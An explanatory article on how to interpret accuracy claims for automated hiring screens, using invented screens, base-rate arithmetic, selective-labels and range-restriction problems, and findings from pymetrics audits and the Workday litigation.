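# Accuracy Claims for Automated Hiring Screens: How to Check Them and What Audits Have Found

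## What an automated hiring screen does and how it can be wrong

An automated hiring screen is software that scores, ranks, recommends or rejects job applicants before an employer decides whom to interview. Employers began using this software as online applications multiplied. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that the average job posting in the early 2010s drew almost 120 applicants. By the end of the decade, a corporate posting drew about 250, of whom four to six typically got an interview.

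Sellers and buyers of automated hiring screens may sum up a screen's quality in a single figure, such as "almost 100% accurate". What that figure means for a qualified applicant depends on what the software does with an application and which of its mistakes the figure includes.

### One application, step by step

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million job applications from December 2018 to December 2022, obtained from pymetrics, a vendor of game-based assessments. The employer sends each applicant to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning ability. The platform turns the applicant's play into many numbers, called features. A classifier, a program that has learned from examples to sort cases into classes, converts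 the features into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 produces "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend". The employer receives the result and decides whom to interview.

To train the classifier for each client, pymetrics used the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. A high score therefore means that the applicant plays more like people who already hold the job than like other players, not necessarily that she would do the job well.

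On average, the classifiers did not recommend 41.8% of applications, or about 1,000 of the 2,404 that an average position drew. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, reasoning that no employer can read 2,404 applications by hand, but they did not observe what employers did with the results. The other 1,400 applicants had only reached the pool that a recruiter might consider. A screen could also affect an applicant's later applications, because pymetrics reused her stored features if she applied to another of its clients within 330 days.

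### Rules, classifiers, games and language models

The simplest screens apply rules. The employer names a degree, a licence or a keyword, and the software removes or demotes applications that lack it. Rules can also exclude people for something their résumés contain. Fuller and colleagues found that, among employers that used software to filter or rank applicants, 48% filtered out candidates for middle-skills jobs (broadly, jobs that do not call for a degree) if their résumés showed a gap in employment of more than six months. The filter excludes these candidates whether the gap came from idleness, a difficult pregnancy or a military spouse's move. A keyword rule can also wrongly remove or demote applicants who have the skill but describe it in different words from the job description.

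UKG, a maker of personnel software, computes a match score as a weighted average of scores for skills, education, work experience and licences. In its example, an applicant who lists only "Delivery Driving" gets a low skills score for a posting that lists only "Office Management". Workday, whose recruiting software many large companies use, offers a feature called Candidate Skills Match. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes Workday's explanation that the software extracts skills from the job posting and from the application or résumé, compares them, and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Required skills carry extra weight, according to Workday's guide. Customers can switch the feature off, and Workday denies that it screens anyone out.

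The software can also mark an application "pending" or "unable to score". Neither result is a pass or a rejection, and an accuracy figure that leaves out these applications covers only the ones the software scored.

A trained classifier, like those used at pymetrics, derives its criteria from past examples rather than following rules that someone wrote. Game and video assessments collect new evidence from the applicant instead of relying on what she has written. The State Bar of California's *Artificial Intelligence and Bias in Recruitment and Hiring* (2026) describes some video systems that analyse faces and speech patterns to evaluate tone, affect or "cultural fit".

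The newest screens use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to compare a résumé with the job's requirements. In August 2026 Workday announced that such a model would take over matching basic qualifications and assigning the final grade in HiredScore Spotlight, another of its products. The model checks each requirement separately against the résumé and gives the recruiter a plain-language explanation. Workday says the change improves accuracy. The explanations should at least make a mistaken grade easier to catch if a recruiter opens the candidate's file.

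Whether anyone opens an application depends on the last step, which may be a threshold, such as pymetrics's cut at 0.5, or a ranking. HiredScore's grades work more like a ranking. Workday, in *Concept* (2023), defines them from A, for a candidate who meets or exceeds the basic requirements, down to D, for one who does not meet them, and suggests listing the most qualified first when there are many to review. A ranking rejects nobody outright, but in practice the cut-off is wherever the recruiter stops reading, which varies with the day and the number of applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work with smaller pools, in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time.

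Moving the cut-off changes the errors even if the software stays the same. If pymetrics had required a score of 0.7, fewer unsuitable people would have passed, but more of the suitable ones would have failed. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular screen at a particular setting, not to a whole brand. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday told a court that two different companies built three of its features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. Workday is arguing as a defendant, but if it is right, no single percentage could describe the accuracy of "Workday's AI".

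### The four possible outcomes

Suppose someone knows which applicants are qualified, meaning they meet the job's requirements. Every decision by a screen then belongs in one of four boxes. The numbers below describe an invented screen with 100 applicants.

| | Qualified applicant | Unqualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen passes** | Correct pass: 30 | False positive: 20 |
| **Screen rejects** | False negative (wrongful rejection): 10 | Correct rejection: 40 |

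The *base rate* is the share of applicants who are qualified, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are correct. The screen correctly passed 30 applicants and correctly rejected 40, so its accuracy is 70%.

The remaining measures each use only part of the table. *Recall* is the share of qualified applicants whom the screen passes, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The *miss rate* is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects, here 10 of 40, or 25%. Recall and the miss rate always add up to 100%. *Precision* is the share of passed applicants who are qualified, here 30 of 50, or 60%.

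A qualified applicant needs the miss rate to know how likely the screen is to reject her, while a recruiter needs precision to know how many interviews will go to unsuitable people. Accuracy can't replace either measure because it includes correct rejections, which can make up nearly all of the figure when few applicants are qualified.

Any flaw in the definition of "qualified" also affects all of these rates. Many screens compare applicants with the job posting, but employers often hire people who do not meet every requirement in it. In the survey by Fuller and colleagues, 47% of business leaders said that half or fewer of their recent middle-skills hires had met every requirement in the posting. Only 21% said that all of their high-skills hires had. Postings are also often old. When hiring for a middle-skills job, 72% of employers reused an existing posting with little or no change. A screen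 can match résumés to such a posting without error and still reject people the employer would gladly have hired.

### Why employers notice one error and miss the other

An employer can discover a false positive, which is an unqualified applicant whom the screen passes. A manager wastes an hour interviewing the applicant, and someone complains about the quality of the shortlist. If the interview doesn't reveal the problem, the applicant's first months on the job may.

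An employer usually doesn't notice a false negative, which occurs when the screen rejects a qualified applicant. The applicant receives a form email or hears nothing, then applies elsewhere, and no recruiter sees the application. The employer can roughly estimate the screen's precision from its own interviews, but it has no comparable data on recall unless it examines some of the rejected applicants.

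An employer may not notice that a screen is rejecting qualified applicants, because enough of them can still get through to fill the interviews. Suppose that 40 of 250 applicants are qualified and the screen rejects 30 of them. The remaining ten are more than enough for four to six interviews. The employer hires someone good and reasonably concludes that the screen works, although it rejected three-quarters of the qualified applicants. The only complaints come from managers who met unsuitable people, so whoever configures the screen is under pressure to make it stricter.

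Employers suspect that this happens. Among those with a recruitment management system (software that handles tasks such as scoring candidates and scheduling interviews), 94% told Fuller and colleagues that their hiring process filters out people who could do a middle-skills job but do not fit the exact criteria. For high-skills jobs, the figure was 88%. Both figures combine the answers "sometimes", "often" and "always". They are good evidence that employers believe false negatives occur, but can hardly be used to estimate how many there are.

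### How many people this affects

The largest figures come from litigation against Workday. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs, citing a company witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. The law firm Proskauer notes that Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected, which is about three years' worth at the 2024 rate.

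These totals count everything that went through the software, whether or not an AI feature scored it. Workday's November 2026 filings give some indication of how much was not scored. Bot Mutiny reports that, of the employers plaintiffs named in their declarations, 112 had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. Those employers are not a random sample of Workday's more than 11,500 customers, so the proportion can't be applied to the 356 million.

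Dividing 27 million offers by 356 million applications gives an offer rate of a little under 8%. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who are qualified, could be well above that, or in some occupations below it. The number of offers depends on how many vacancies there are, so if 20 qualified people apply for one job, 19 of them go without an offer. One person may also send out dozens of applications, and some offers go to people who turn out to be unsuitable.

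Adoption figures need the same care, and the most common one has changed a good deal as sources have repeated it. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) states that "Ninety percent of U.S. employers use AI screening tools". The research paper behind that article, by Bommasani and colleagues, says "over 90%" of US employers rely on hiring algorithms, and cites *Hidden Workers*. The State Bar of California says "more than 90 percent of employers" use automated decision-making tools, and cites a World Economic Forum article.

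Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020, all at organisations with at least 50 employees. Of these employers, 63% used a recruitment management system; in the United States, 75% did. According to the report, 94% used "their" system to filter or rank applicants at the start for middle-skills jobs, and 92% did so for high-skills jobs. These must be shares of the employers that had a system, since more than a third had none. That means about 59% of all the employers surveyed used a system this way for middle-skills jobs, or about 70% in the United States if American users answered like the rest.

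The survey supports the claim that by early 2020, most medium-sized and large employers in three rich countries used software to filter or rank applicants. Even the lower figure can include employers whose software uses no machine learning, such as a recruitment management system that drops every applicant without a driving licence. The survey also left out small firms and took place years before language-model screeners came on the market. It therefore doesn't show how many employers now use AI to filter or rank applicants, or for what share of their applications.

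Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level positions as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI, so even a small rate of mistaken rejections can affect a great many people. A screen's records do not contain that rate. Bommasani and colleagues had the score and outcome of some four million applications and still could not determine how many rejections were mistaken, because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Anyone who claims that a screen is "almost 100% accurate" must have found another way to identify mistakes or ignored the problem, and a reader would need to know which before believing the claim.

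## Turning an accuracy percentage into numbers of people

Even if the maker of a screen has a sound way to decide which applicants are qualified and counts every mistake, the accuracy figure doesn't show how many qualified applicants the screen rejected. This is easier to see with counts of people than with percentages.

### Three screens and 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a job and 200 of them are qualified, a base rate of 2%. Screen A, the first of three invented screens, rejects everyone. That decision is wrong for the 200 qualified applicants and right for the other 9,800, so the screen is 98% accurate. Screen B passes 150 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. Screen C passes 190 qualified and 490 unqualified applicants.

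| | Screen A | Screen B | Screen C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed | 0 | 150 | 190 |
| Qualified, rejected | 200 | 50 | 10 |
| Unqualified, passed | 0 | 100 | 490 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 9,800 | 9,700 | 9,310 |
| **Accuracy** | 98% | 98.5% | 95% |
| **Miss rate** | 100% | 25% | 5% |
| **Precision** | none (nobody passes) | 60% | 28% |

Screen C is the least accurate of the three, but it wrongly rejects the fewest people. It makes 500 mistakes to Screen B's 150, but 490 of them are unqualified people it passes. The recruiter therefore has 680 applications to read instead of 250, and fewer than three in ten come from qualified people. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of her time compared with that of a lost candidate, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure.

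An employer that bought Screen A would interview nobody, yet its seller could truthfully advertise 98%.

### How much an accuracy figure leaves open

Accuracy is a weighted average of two rates, and the base rate sets the weights:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × share of unqualified applicants rejected

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) derives the same formula for medicine, where recall is called "sensitivity" and the share of healthy people who test negative is called "specificity". For Screen B, the formula gives 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.015 + 0.970 = 0.985. With a base rate of 2%, recall can add at most two percentage points to accuracy, so Screen A is still 98% accurate with a recall of zero.

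A reader who knows only the accuracy and the base rate can work out the highest and lowest possible miss rates. An accuracy of 98.5% means 150 mistakes among 10,000 applicants. If all 150 are qualified people whom the screen rejected, it missed 150 of the 200 qualified applicants, or 75%. If all 150 are unqualified people whom it passed, the miss rate is zero.

The general rule follows in the same way. Write *A* for accuracy and *b* for the base rate. Among *N* applicants there are (1 − *A*) × *N* mistakes and *b* × *N* qualified people, so the miss rate can be anything from 0 up to

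(1 − *A*) / *b*

with a cap at 1, because a screen can't reject more qualified applicants than there are. The lower limit of 0 holds as long as the mistakes don't outnumber the unqualified applicants, which is true of any high accuracy figure at a low base rate. The table shows the highest miss rate that each combination allows.

| Accuracy | Base rate 1% | Base rate 2% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
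|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 98.5% | 100% | 75% | 15% | 3% |
| 99% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |

These figures are the highest possible miss rates, and the actual rates can be much lower. Screen C's accuracy of 95% would allow a miss rate of 100%, but its actual miss rate is 5%. For accuracy alone to guarantee a miss rate that low at a base rate of 2%, a buyer would have to require 99.9% accuracy, or no more than ten mistakes in 10,000 decisions.

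The employer can remove the uncertainty with a number it already has, the number of applicants the screen passed. Screen B passed 250 people, 50 more than the 200 who were qualified, so it must have made 50 more false positives than false negatives. The two total 150, so there are 100 false positives and 50 false negatives. The least reliable input is the base rate, which the employer usually has to guess. If only 150 applicants were qualified, the same accuracy and the same 250 passes would mean 25 false negatives and a miss rate of 17%.

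### "99.5% of our rejections were correct"

A seller could also respond to worries about wrongful rejection by quoting the share of rejections that were correct, but that share can be high even when a screen rejects a large fraction of the qualified applicants. Screen B rejected 9,750 people, of whom 9,700 were unqualified, so 99.5% of its rejections were correct. The other 50 people it rejected were a quarter of all the qualified applicants.

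Statisticians call this measure the *negative predictive value*. Vrieze's university lecture slides, *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, define it as the probability that someone who scores negative on a test is a noncase. When qualified applicants are rare, even a screen that ignores qualifications scores high. Screen A gets 98% by rejecting everyone. A coin toss would reject about 5,000 applicants, including about 100 qualified people, half of all the qualified people who applied. It would also score 98%, only two percentage points below a perfect screen.

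The figure is misleading because it is calculated from all 9,750 people Screen B rejected. The 50 wrongful rejections are about 0.5% of that group, but 25% of the 200 qualified people.

### Who needs which rate

The software company Posit groups these measures by whether they start from the truth or from the prediction. Recall is the share of qualified applicants whom the screen passes, while precision is the share of passed applicants who are qualified. An employer sees the applicants who passed, so it needs precision. A qualified applicant knows her own abilities, so she needs the miss rate, which is the share of qualified applicants the screen rejects.

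A regulator who suspects discrimination needs the selection rate or the miss rate for each group, because a single rate for all applicants cannot show how the groups differ.

"Different stakeholders focus on different metrics", according to *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), a set of notes on a tutorial by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The notes list accuracy as one of these metrics. It would suit someone for whom every mistake is equally bad, but it is hard to think of anyone in hiring for whom wasting an hour of a manager's time is as bad as denying a qualified person the chance of a job.

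### Why people confuse the rates

One cause of the confusion is *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that a set of 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer.

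The estimates averaged 50% among people who believed that engineers were the minority and 55% among people who believed that they were the majority. The gap should have been far wider, because a sketch that justifies an estimate of 50% when engineers are the minority justifies about 84% when they are the majority. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, the participants correctly answered 30% and 70%. But a sketch that Kahneman and Tversky had written to contain no clue to the man's profession moved the typical answer to 50% in both groups. A screen's verdict is also information about one person, and a recruiter who sees it may similarly forget how few of the applicants were qualified.

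Training in machine learning doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. In *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, Mike and Hazzan (2022) asked 98 learners on introductory machine-learning courses about a program that detects every photo of a lion but also mistakes 5% of other photos for lions. One photo in 1,000 shows a lion, and the learners had to say how likely a photo is to show one if the program reports a lion. The answer is about 2%, because 1,000 photos include one of a lion and about 50 others that the program mistakes for lions. Of the learners, 61% got it wrong, and 32% chose 95%.

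Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, attribute much of people's difficulty with Bayesian reasoning to the way experimenters present the numbers. Their main example is a screening test for breast cancer. The disease affects 1% of the women tested, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but in an earlier study they cite, 95 of 100 physicians put that chance at 70 to 80%.

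The same problem is much easier with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer. Researchers call such counts *natural frequencies*. They already include the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to remember it, and the calculation takes only one addition and one division.

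The closest evidence on the people who buy hiring software comes from Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*. They gave business problems to 440 management students and executives. The participants answered 19.7% correctly when the problems used percentages and 38.8% correctly when they used natural frequencies. None of the problems concerned hiring. Most of the wrong answers were too low, so managers who misread a screen's figures may not always overrate the screen.

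Counts help, but most people still get these problems wrong. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved such problems when given probabilities and 24% when given counts (natural frequencies). In the paper's own study, many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and then got lost. Tree diagrams seem to help further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% of answers were correct when participants read the counts as text, and 60% when they saw them in a tree.

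Software can make people's neglect of base rates worse. In a small experiment reported in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with the help of an AI tool. One version of the tool was trained on data with too many cases of dengue, the rarest of the three diseases in the study. The tool's bias and the participants' own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. A hiring screen trained on data with a higher share of suitable people than the real applicant pool might affect recruiters in the same way, though the experiment did not involve hiring.

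### Hiring statistics that allowed for base rates

In 1939 the personnel psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* for employers who used tests to choose staff. O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables* reprints them. The employer needs three numbers: the share of present employees who are satisfactory (the base rate), the share of applicants it will take (the *selection ratio*), and the correlation between test scores and job performance. With these, it can look up in the tables the share of the people selected who will be satisfactory, which is the precision.

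With a base rate of 5%, if a test has no correlation with performance, 5% of the people hired will be satisfactory, no matter what share of applicants the employer hires. With a weak correlation of 0.15, stricter selection raises that figure to 7% when the employer hires the top 20% of applicants and 9% when it hires the top 5%.

The tables list only precision, but recall, the share of satisfactory candidates the screen selects, can be calculated by multiplying precision by the selection ratio and dividing by the base rate. Selecting the top 20% finds 28% of the satisfactory candidates (7% × 20% ÷ 5%), and selecting the top 5% finds 9% (9% × 5% ÷ 5%). The stricter cutoff raises precision from 7% to 9%, but it also raises the share of satisfactory candidates missed from 72% to 91%.

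Meehl and Rosen (1955) set a harder standard for any accuracy figure in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They were writing about psychological tests in clinics, where psychologists can often predict accurately just by knowing how common a condition is. They argued that an efficient test must produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They found most of the published tests difficult or impossible to evaluate, partly because "base rates are virtually never reported".

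In the example above, Screen A uses only the base rate and rejects everyone. Screen B is half a percentage point more accurate than Screen A, and Screen C is three points less accurate. A buyer can ask a seller how many more correct decisions the product makes than a rule that rejects everyone. This question is a good way to spot an uninformative accuracy percentage, but a poor way to choose between Screens B and C, because it counts every mistake as equal. Screen C fails this test but finds 190 of the 200 qualified people.

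### When qualified applicants outnumber interviews

Defenders of strict screening can reasonably object that accuracy and miss rates ignore how many people an employer can interview. If the employer can interview only 50 people, even a perfect method must turn away 150 of the 200 qualified applicants. Counting each of them as a wrongful rejection gives the perfect method a miss rate of 75% and an accuracy of 98.5%, which is the worst case the bound allowed at that accuracy. Yet the employer has no reason to complain, because all 50 interviews go to qualified people. On this view, the proper measure is precision at the top of the list, meaning the share of the 50 interviewees who are qualified.

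The reply also changes the comparison between Screens B and C. If the employer picks its 50 interviewees at random from those who passed, it interviews 30 qualified people with Screen B and 14 with Screen C. A qualified applicant's chance of an interview is then 15% with Screen B and 7% with Screen C, so the stricter Screen B is better for qualified applicants as well as for the employer, despite its higher miss rate. If a recruiter instead reads every application that passed and can recognise the qualified ones, all 50 interviews go to qualified people with either screen, and Screen C's lower miss rate keeps 40 more of them in the running.

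So rejecting a qualified applicant does not by itself show that a screen is bad. A fair count excludes the rejections that no method could avoid. When the employer picks at random from the people Screen B passes, 170 qualified people don't get an interview. Any method would leave out at least 150, because there are only 50 places. The other 20 miss out because unqualified people take 20 of those places.

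But this argument supports using precision, not accuracy, to judge a screen, since Screen A is still 98% accurate while selecting nobody for interview. The argument also applies only when places are scarce. If a hospital has 300 nursing posts and 200 qualified applicants, it loses a nurse it could have hired with every false negative.

Many screens don't select applicants to fill a fixed number of places. The pymetrics classifiers, for instance, applied a cut-off of 0.5 however many interviews were available, so a shortage of interviews can't explain why an applicant received "do not recommend". A shortage also doesn't determine which qualified applicants should miss out, and that choice matters a great deal if most of those who miss out belong to one group.

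### The same sum when half the applicants are qualified

Accuracy is much more informative when qualified and unqualified applicants are about equally common. Suppose now that 5,000 of the 10,000 applicants are qualified, and that each screen passes the same share of each group as before.

| | Screen A | Screen B | Screen C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed | 0 | 3,750 | 4,750 |
| Unqualified, passed | 0 | 51 | 250 |
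| **Accuracy** | 50% | 87% | 95% |
| **Miss rate** | 100% | 25% | 5% |
| **Precision** | none (nobody passes) | 99% | 95% |

When half the applicants are qualified, rejecting everyone is only 50% accurate, and the most accurate screen also has the lowest miss rate. Accuracy at this base rate is the average of recall and the share of unqualified applicants rejected, so a screen can't score well while doing badly on either. An accuracy of 98.5% would mean a miss rate of at most 3%. Screen C becomes more accurate than Screen B once about 17% of applicants are qualified.

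A seller can also create a 50% base rate by testing the screen on equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people. The result is still informative about the screen, but the accuracy percentage doesn't apply to an employer whose applicants are mostly unqualified. Grunau and Linn use an exercise test for coronary disease to show how much accuracy can change with the base rate. In the original study, 227 of the 350 patients had the disease, and the test was 71% accurate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 89% accurate in a group where 5% of patients have the disease and 63% accurate where 90% do.

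Precision changes even more. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on software that detects AI-written text, gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Screen C has the same two rates. If half of 10,000 essays are AI-written, 95% of the essays the detector flags are AI-written. If only 1% are AI-written, it flags 95 of them along with about 495 human ones, and its precision drops to 16%. With no change in the software, Screen C's precision likewise falls from 95% when half the applicants are qualified to 28% when 2% are.

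## Finding out what the percentage was measured against

A vendor marks a screen's decision right or wrong by comparing it with a recorded answer, which machine-learning researchers call the *label*. The label may come from a résumé, a recruiter's decision, a hiring record or a supervisor's rating, and the same software can score very differently on each.

### What a vendor can count as correct

The easiest label to check is the text of the résumé. A program called a parser turns the document into fields such as employer, job title and skills, and a person can see whether each field is right. *AI Resume Screening* (Muscarella, 2026), a guide from the recruitment-software company Braintrust, cites a benchmark in which the best parser scored 0.964 and a commercial one 0.817 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Parsing errors matter because software can't match a skill that the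 parser never extracted. But parsing accuracy doesn't measure how well the software identifies applicants who can do the job.

Some vendors measure accuracy against recruiters' decisions. CVViZ's *What to Look for in AI Resume Screening Software* defines real accuracy as finding the people the buyer's best recruiter would have picked. A high score then means the software can make the same choices as that recruiter. It also repeats the recruiter's mistakes, and the test counts them as correct.

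A worthless screen can also have a high rate of agreement with recruiters. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) examines 88,666 applications to a large US company whose recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone. A program that rejected everyone would have agreed with those recruiters 95% of the time.

A third label is whether the company hired the applicant. At this company about one interview in ten led to a hire, so roughly 0.5% of applicants got a job. According to *Hiring as Exploration*, vendors commonly record everyone who did not get an interview as a failure. Measured against those labels, a program that rejects everyone is about 99.5% accurate. The paper's own basic model used only interviewed applicants, because their outcomes were known. Given one interviewee who was hired and one who was not, the model ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time, compared with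 50% for a coin toss.

None of these labels records how well anyone did the job. Screenz, another vendor, concedes in *Does Your AI Screening Score Actually Predict Anything?* that most accuracy claims in the industry describe how well a profile matches a job description, which is "not the same thing as predicting how someone will actually perform".

### Resemblance to current employees: the pymetrics case

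Pymetrics used a fourth label, whether someone already held the job. It trained classifiers to distinguish a client's current employees from random profiles in the Pymetrics database. Bommasani and colleagues note that an employer influenced its classifier mainly by choosing which employees to include.

Job performance did play some part in that choice. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes a 2020 audit of the company's source code, which pymetrics paid for through a grant to their university. According to the paper, clients supplied performance data on the employees who played the games, and pymetrics looked for applicants who resembled the high performers. Nobody had checked whether the people behind the random profiles could do the job.

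An accuracy figure based on these labels could be higher for a worse screen than for a better one. Suppose a vendor tests two screens on 50 good employees and 50 random profiles, and ten of the random people would also do the job well. A screen that judged ability perfectly would pass all 50 employees and those ten people. The test would count the ten as mistakes, so the screen would score 90%. A screen that only recognised habits people pick up on the job could score 100%.

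The outside studies of pymetrics don't show how well its scores predicted job performance. Wilson and colleagues checked whether the company tested its models for differences between groups as it said it did, but their audit didn't cover job performance. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of it. The audit report does quote a pymetrics document that mentions "concurrent criterion-related validity metrics", which come from comparing current employees' scores with their performance at about the same time. A buyer would learn more from such results than from resemblance alone.

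### Why wrongful rejections never enter the data

Of these labels, only later job performance bears directly on who would do the job well. But it is usually a supervisor's rating, which can be wrong, and it exists only for people who were hired.

Suppose an employer uses Screen B, the invented screen that passes 150 of 200 qualified applicants and 100 others. The employer hires 20 of these 250 people, and a year later supervisors rate 18 of the 20 as good. The vendor reports that the screen was right 90% of the time. The 50 qualified people it rejected have no ratings, so they can't count as mistakes. If it had rejected 100 qualified people, the same 20 hires could still have produced the 90%. Nobody could get the job without passing the screen, so every good employee on record passed it, and its recall in this data is automatically 100%.

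Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while working for a lender. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer approved a loan that the software would have refused, but if the officer refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment to record.

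An employer that hasn't installed a screen yet can do something similar with its own past hires. Muscarella recommends putting the original applications of everyone hired in the past two years through the software and counting how many it would have passed. Any good employee it rejects is a wrongful rejection that the employer can confirm from that person's performance record. The test is cheap and useful, but a screen that passes everyone gets a perfect score, and so may one that the vendor trained on the same people. The test also leaves out anyone the old process wrongly rejected.

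The missing outcomes also limit comparisons between a screen and the recruiters it might replace. Suppose the screen would pass 200 people whom the recruiters rejected. On these people, the screen could make anywhere from 200 fewer mistakes than the recruiters, if all are qualified, to 200 more, if none are. The records can't narrow that range without further assumptions. Applicants rejected by both don't affect the comparison, but they do affect the miss rate, so a screen can make fewer mistakes than the recruiters even when nobody knows how many qualified people either turned away.

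Past decisions can also distort the records that do exist. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes a hypothetical manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if their interviews were below average. The interviews are not recorded in the data. A program trained on his hires could learn that women with good résumés perform poorly, and a test on the same hires would appear to confirm it.

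*Hiring as Exploration* uses three methods to get around the problem. The simplest is to test the software only on applicants who were interviewed, which gives recruiters no credit for the weak candidates they already removed. Another is to use the results of similar interviewed applicants to estimate how the others would have fared. This works if the recruiters saw nothing important that is missing from the data, which is plausible here because they never met the applicants.

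The third method relies on the company having assigned applicants to recruiters more or less at random. A fairly lenient recruiter passed 50% more applicants than a fairly strict one, so some borderline applicants got an interview only because of who read their résumé. Their interview results show whether a high score from the software meant a better chance of being hired. All three methods gave similar results, which is reassuring, but they estimate whom the company would have hired, not who would have done the job well. To get direct evidence on rejected applicants, someone has to assess a sample of them.

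### Validity coefficients and range restriction

Psychologists who study hiring usually report a *validity coefficient*, the correlation between people's scores and a measure of their job performance. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Looking only at people who got the job also distorts this figure. If an employer hires only applicants who score above 80 out of 100, its employees' scores vary little, so they correlate less strongly with performance than scores would among all applicants. This effect, called *range restriction*, makes a screen look worse than it is, so a vendor has a legitimate reason to correct for it.

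When the employer hired on the score itself, the standard correction is

corrected correlation = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among employees, and *U* is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. If *r* is 0.25, the corrected figure is 0.36 when *U* is 1.5 and 0.26 when *U* is 1.06. Researchers often have to estimate *U*, and a poor estimate can add a good deal to a validity coefficient.

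*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had been overcorrecting for range restriction for decades. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why. About 80% of the studies tested current employees. Employers had almost never used the test in question to hire them, so range restriction was usually small. Researchers still applied large corrections taken from studies of applicants whom employers had selected with the test. The table compares the revised averages with those the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998.

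| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (set questions and scoring) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) reject the revision. They say that many studies of current employees show range restriction in their own data, and that Sackett and colleagues assumed it away instead of measuring it.

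Much of the argument concerns records from a US government aptitude test. Hunter analysed the older records and found that the spread of scores was about 50% larger among applicants than among employees. *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, applied a similar method to newer records of about 38,000 people and found a difference of only 6%. These are the two values of *U* in the example above. The newer records support a small correction, at least for this test.

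Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the revised list ranks corrected figures alongside uncorrected ones. That is a good reason to distrust the order of the methods, but it gives little support to a vendor who claims near-perfect prediction, because even the highest figure in the table, 0.54, accounts for less than a third of the variation in performance. The list doesn't cover game-based or AI assessments, for which Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for comparable evidence in 2023. Such a product could predict performance better, but its vendor would need to show a study that found this.

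### How the figure can rise without a better screen

A vendor can raise an accuracy figure by adding easy cases to the test. Suppose a screen decides 800 of 1,000 applications correctly. The vendor then adds 4,000 applications from people who lack a required licence, and the screen correctly rejects them all. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 96%, or 4,800 of 5,000 cases, but it still makes the same 200 mistakes on the original 1,000 applications.
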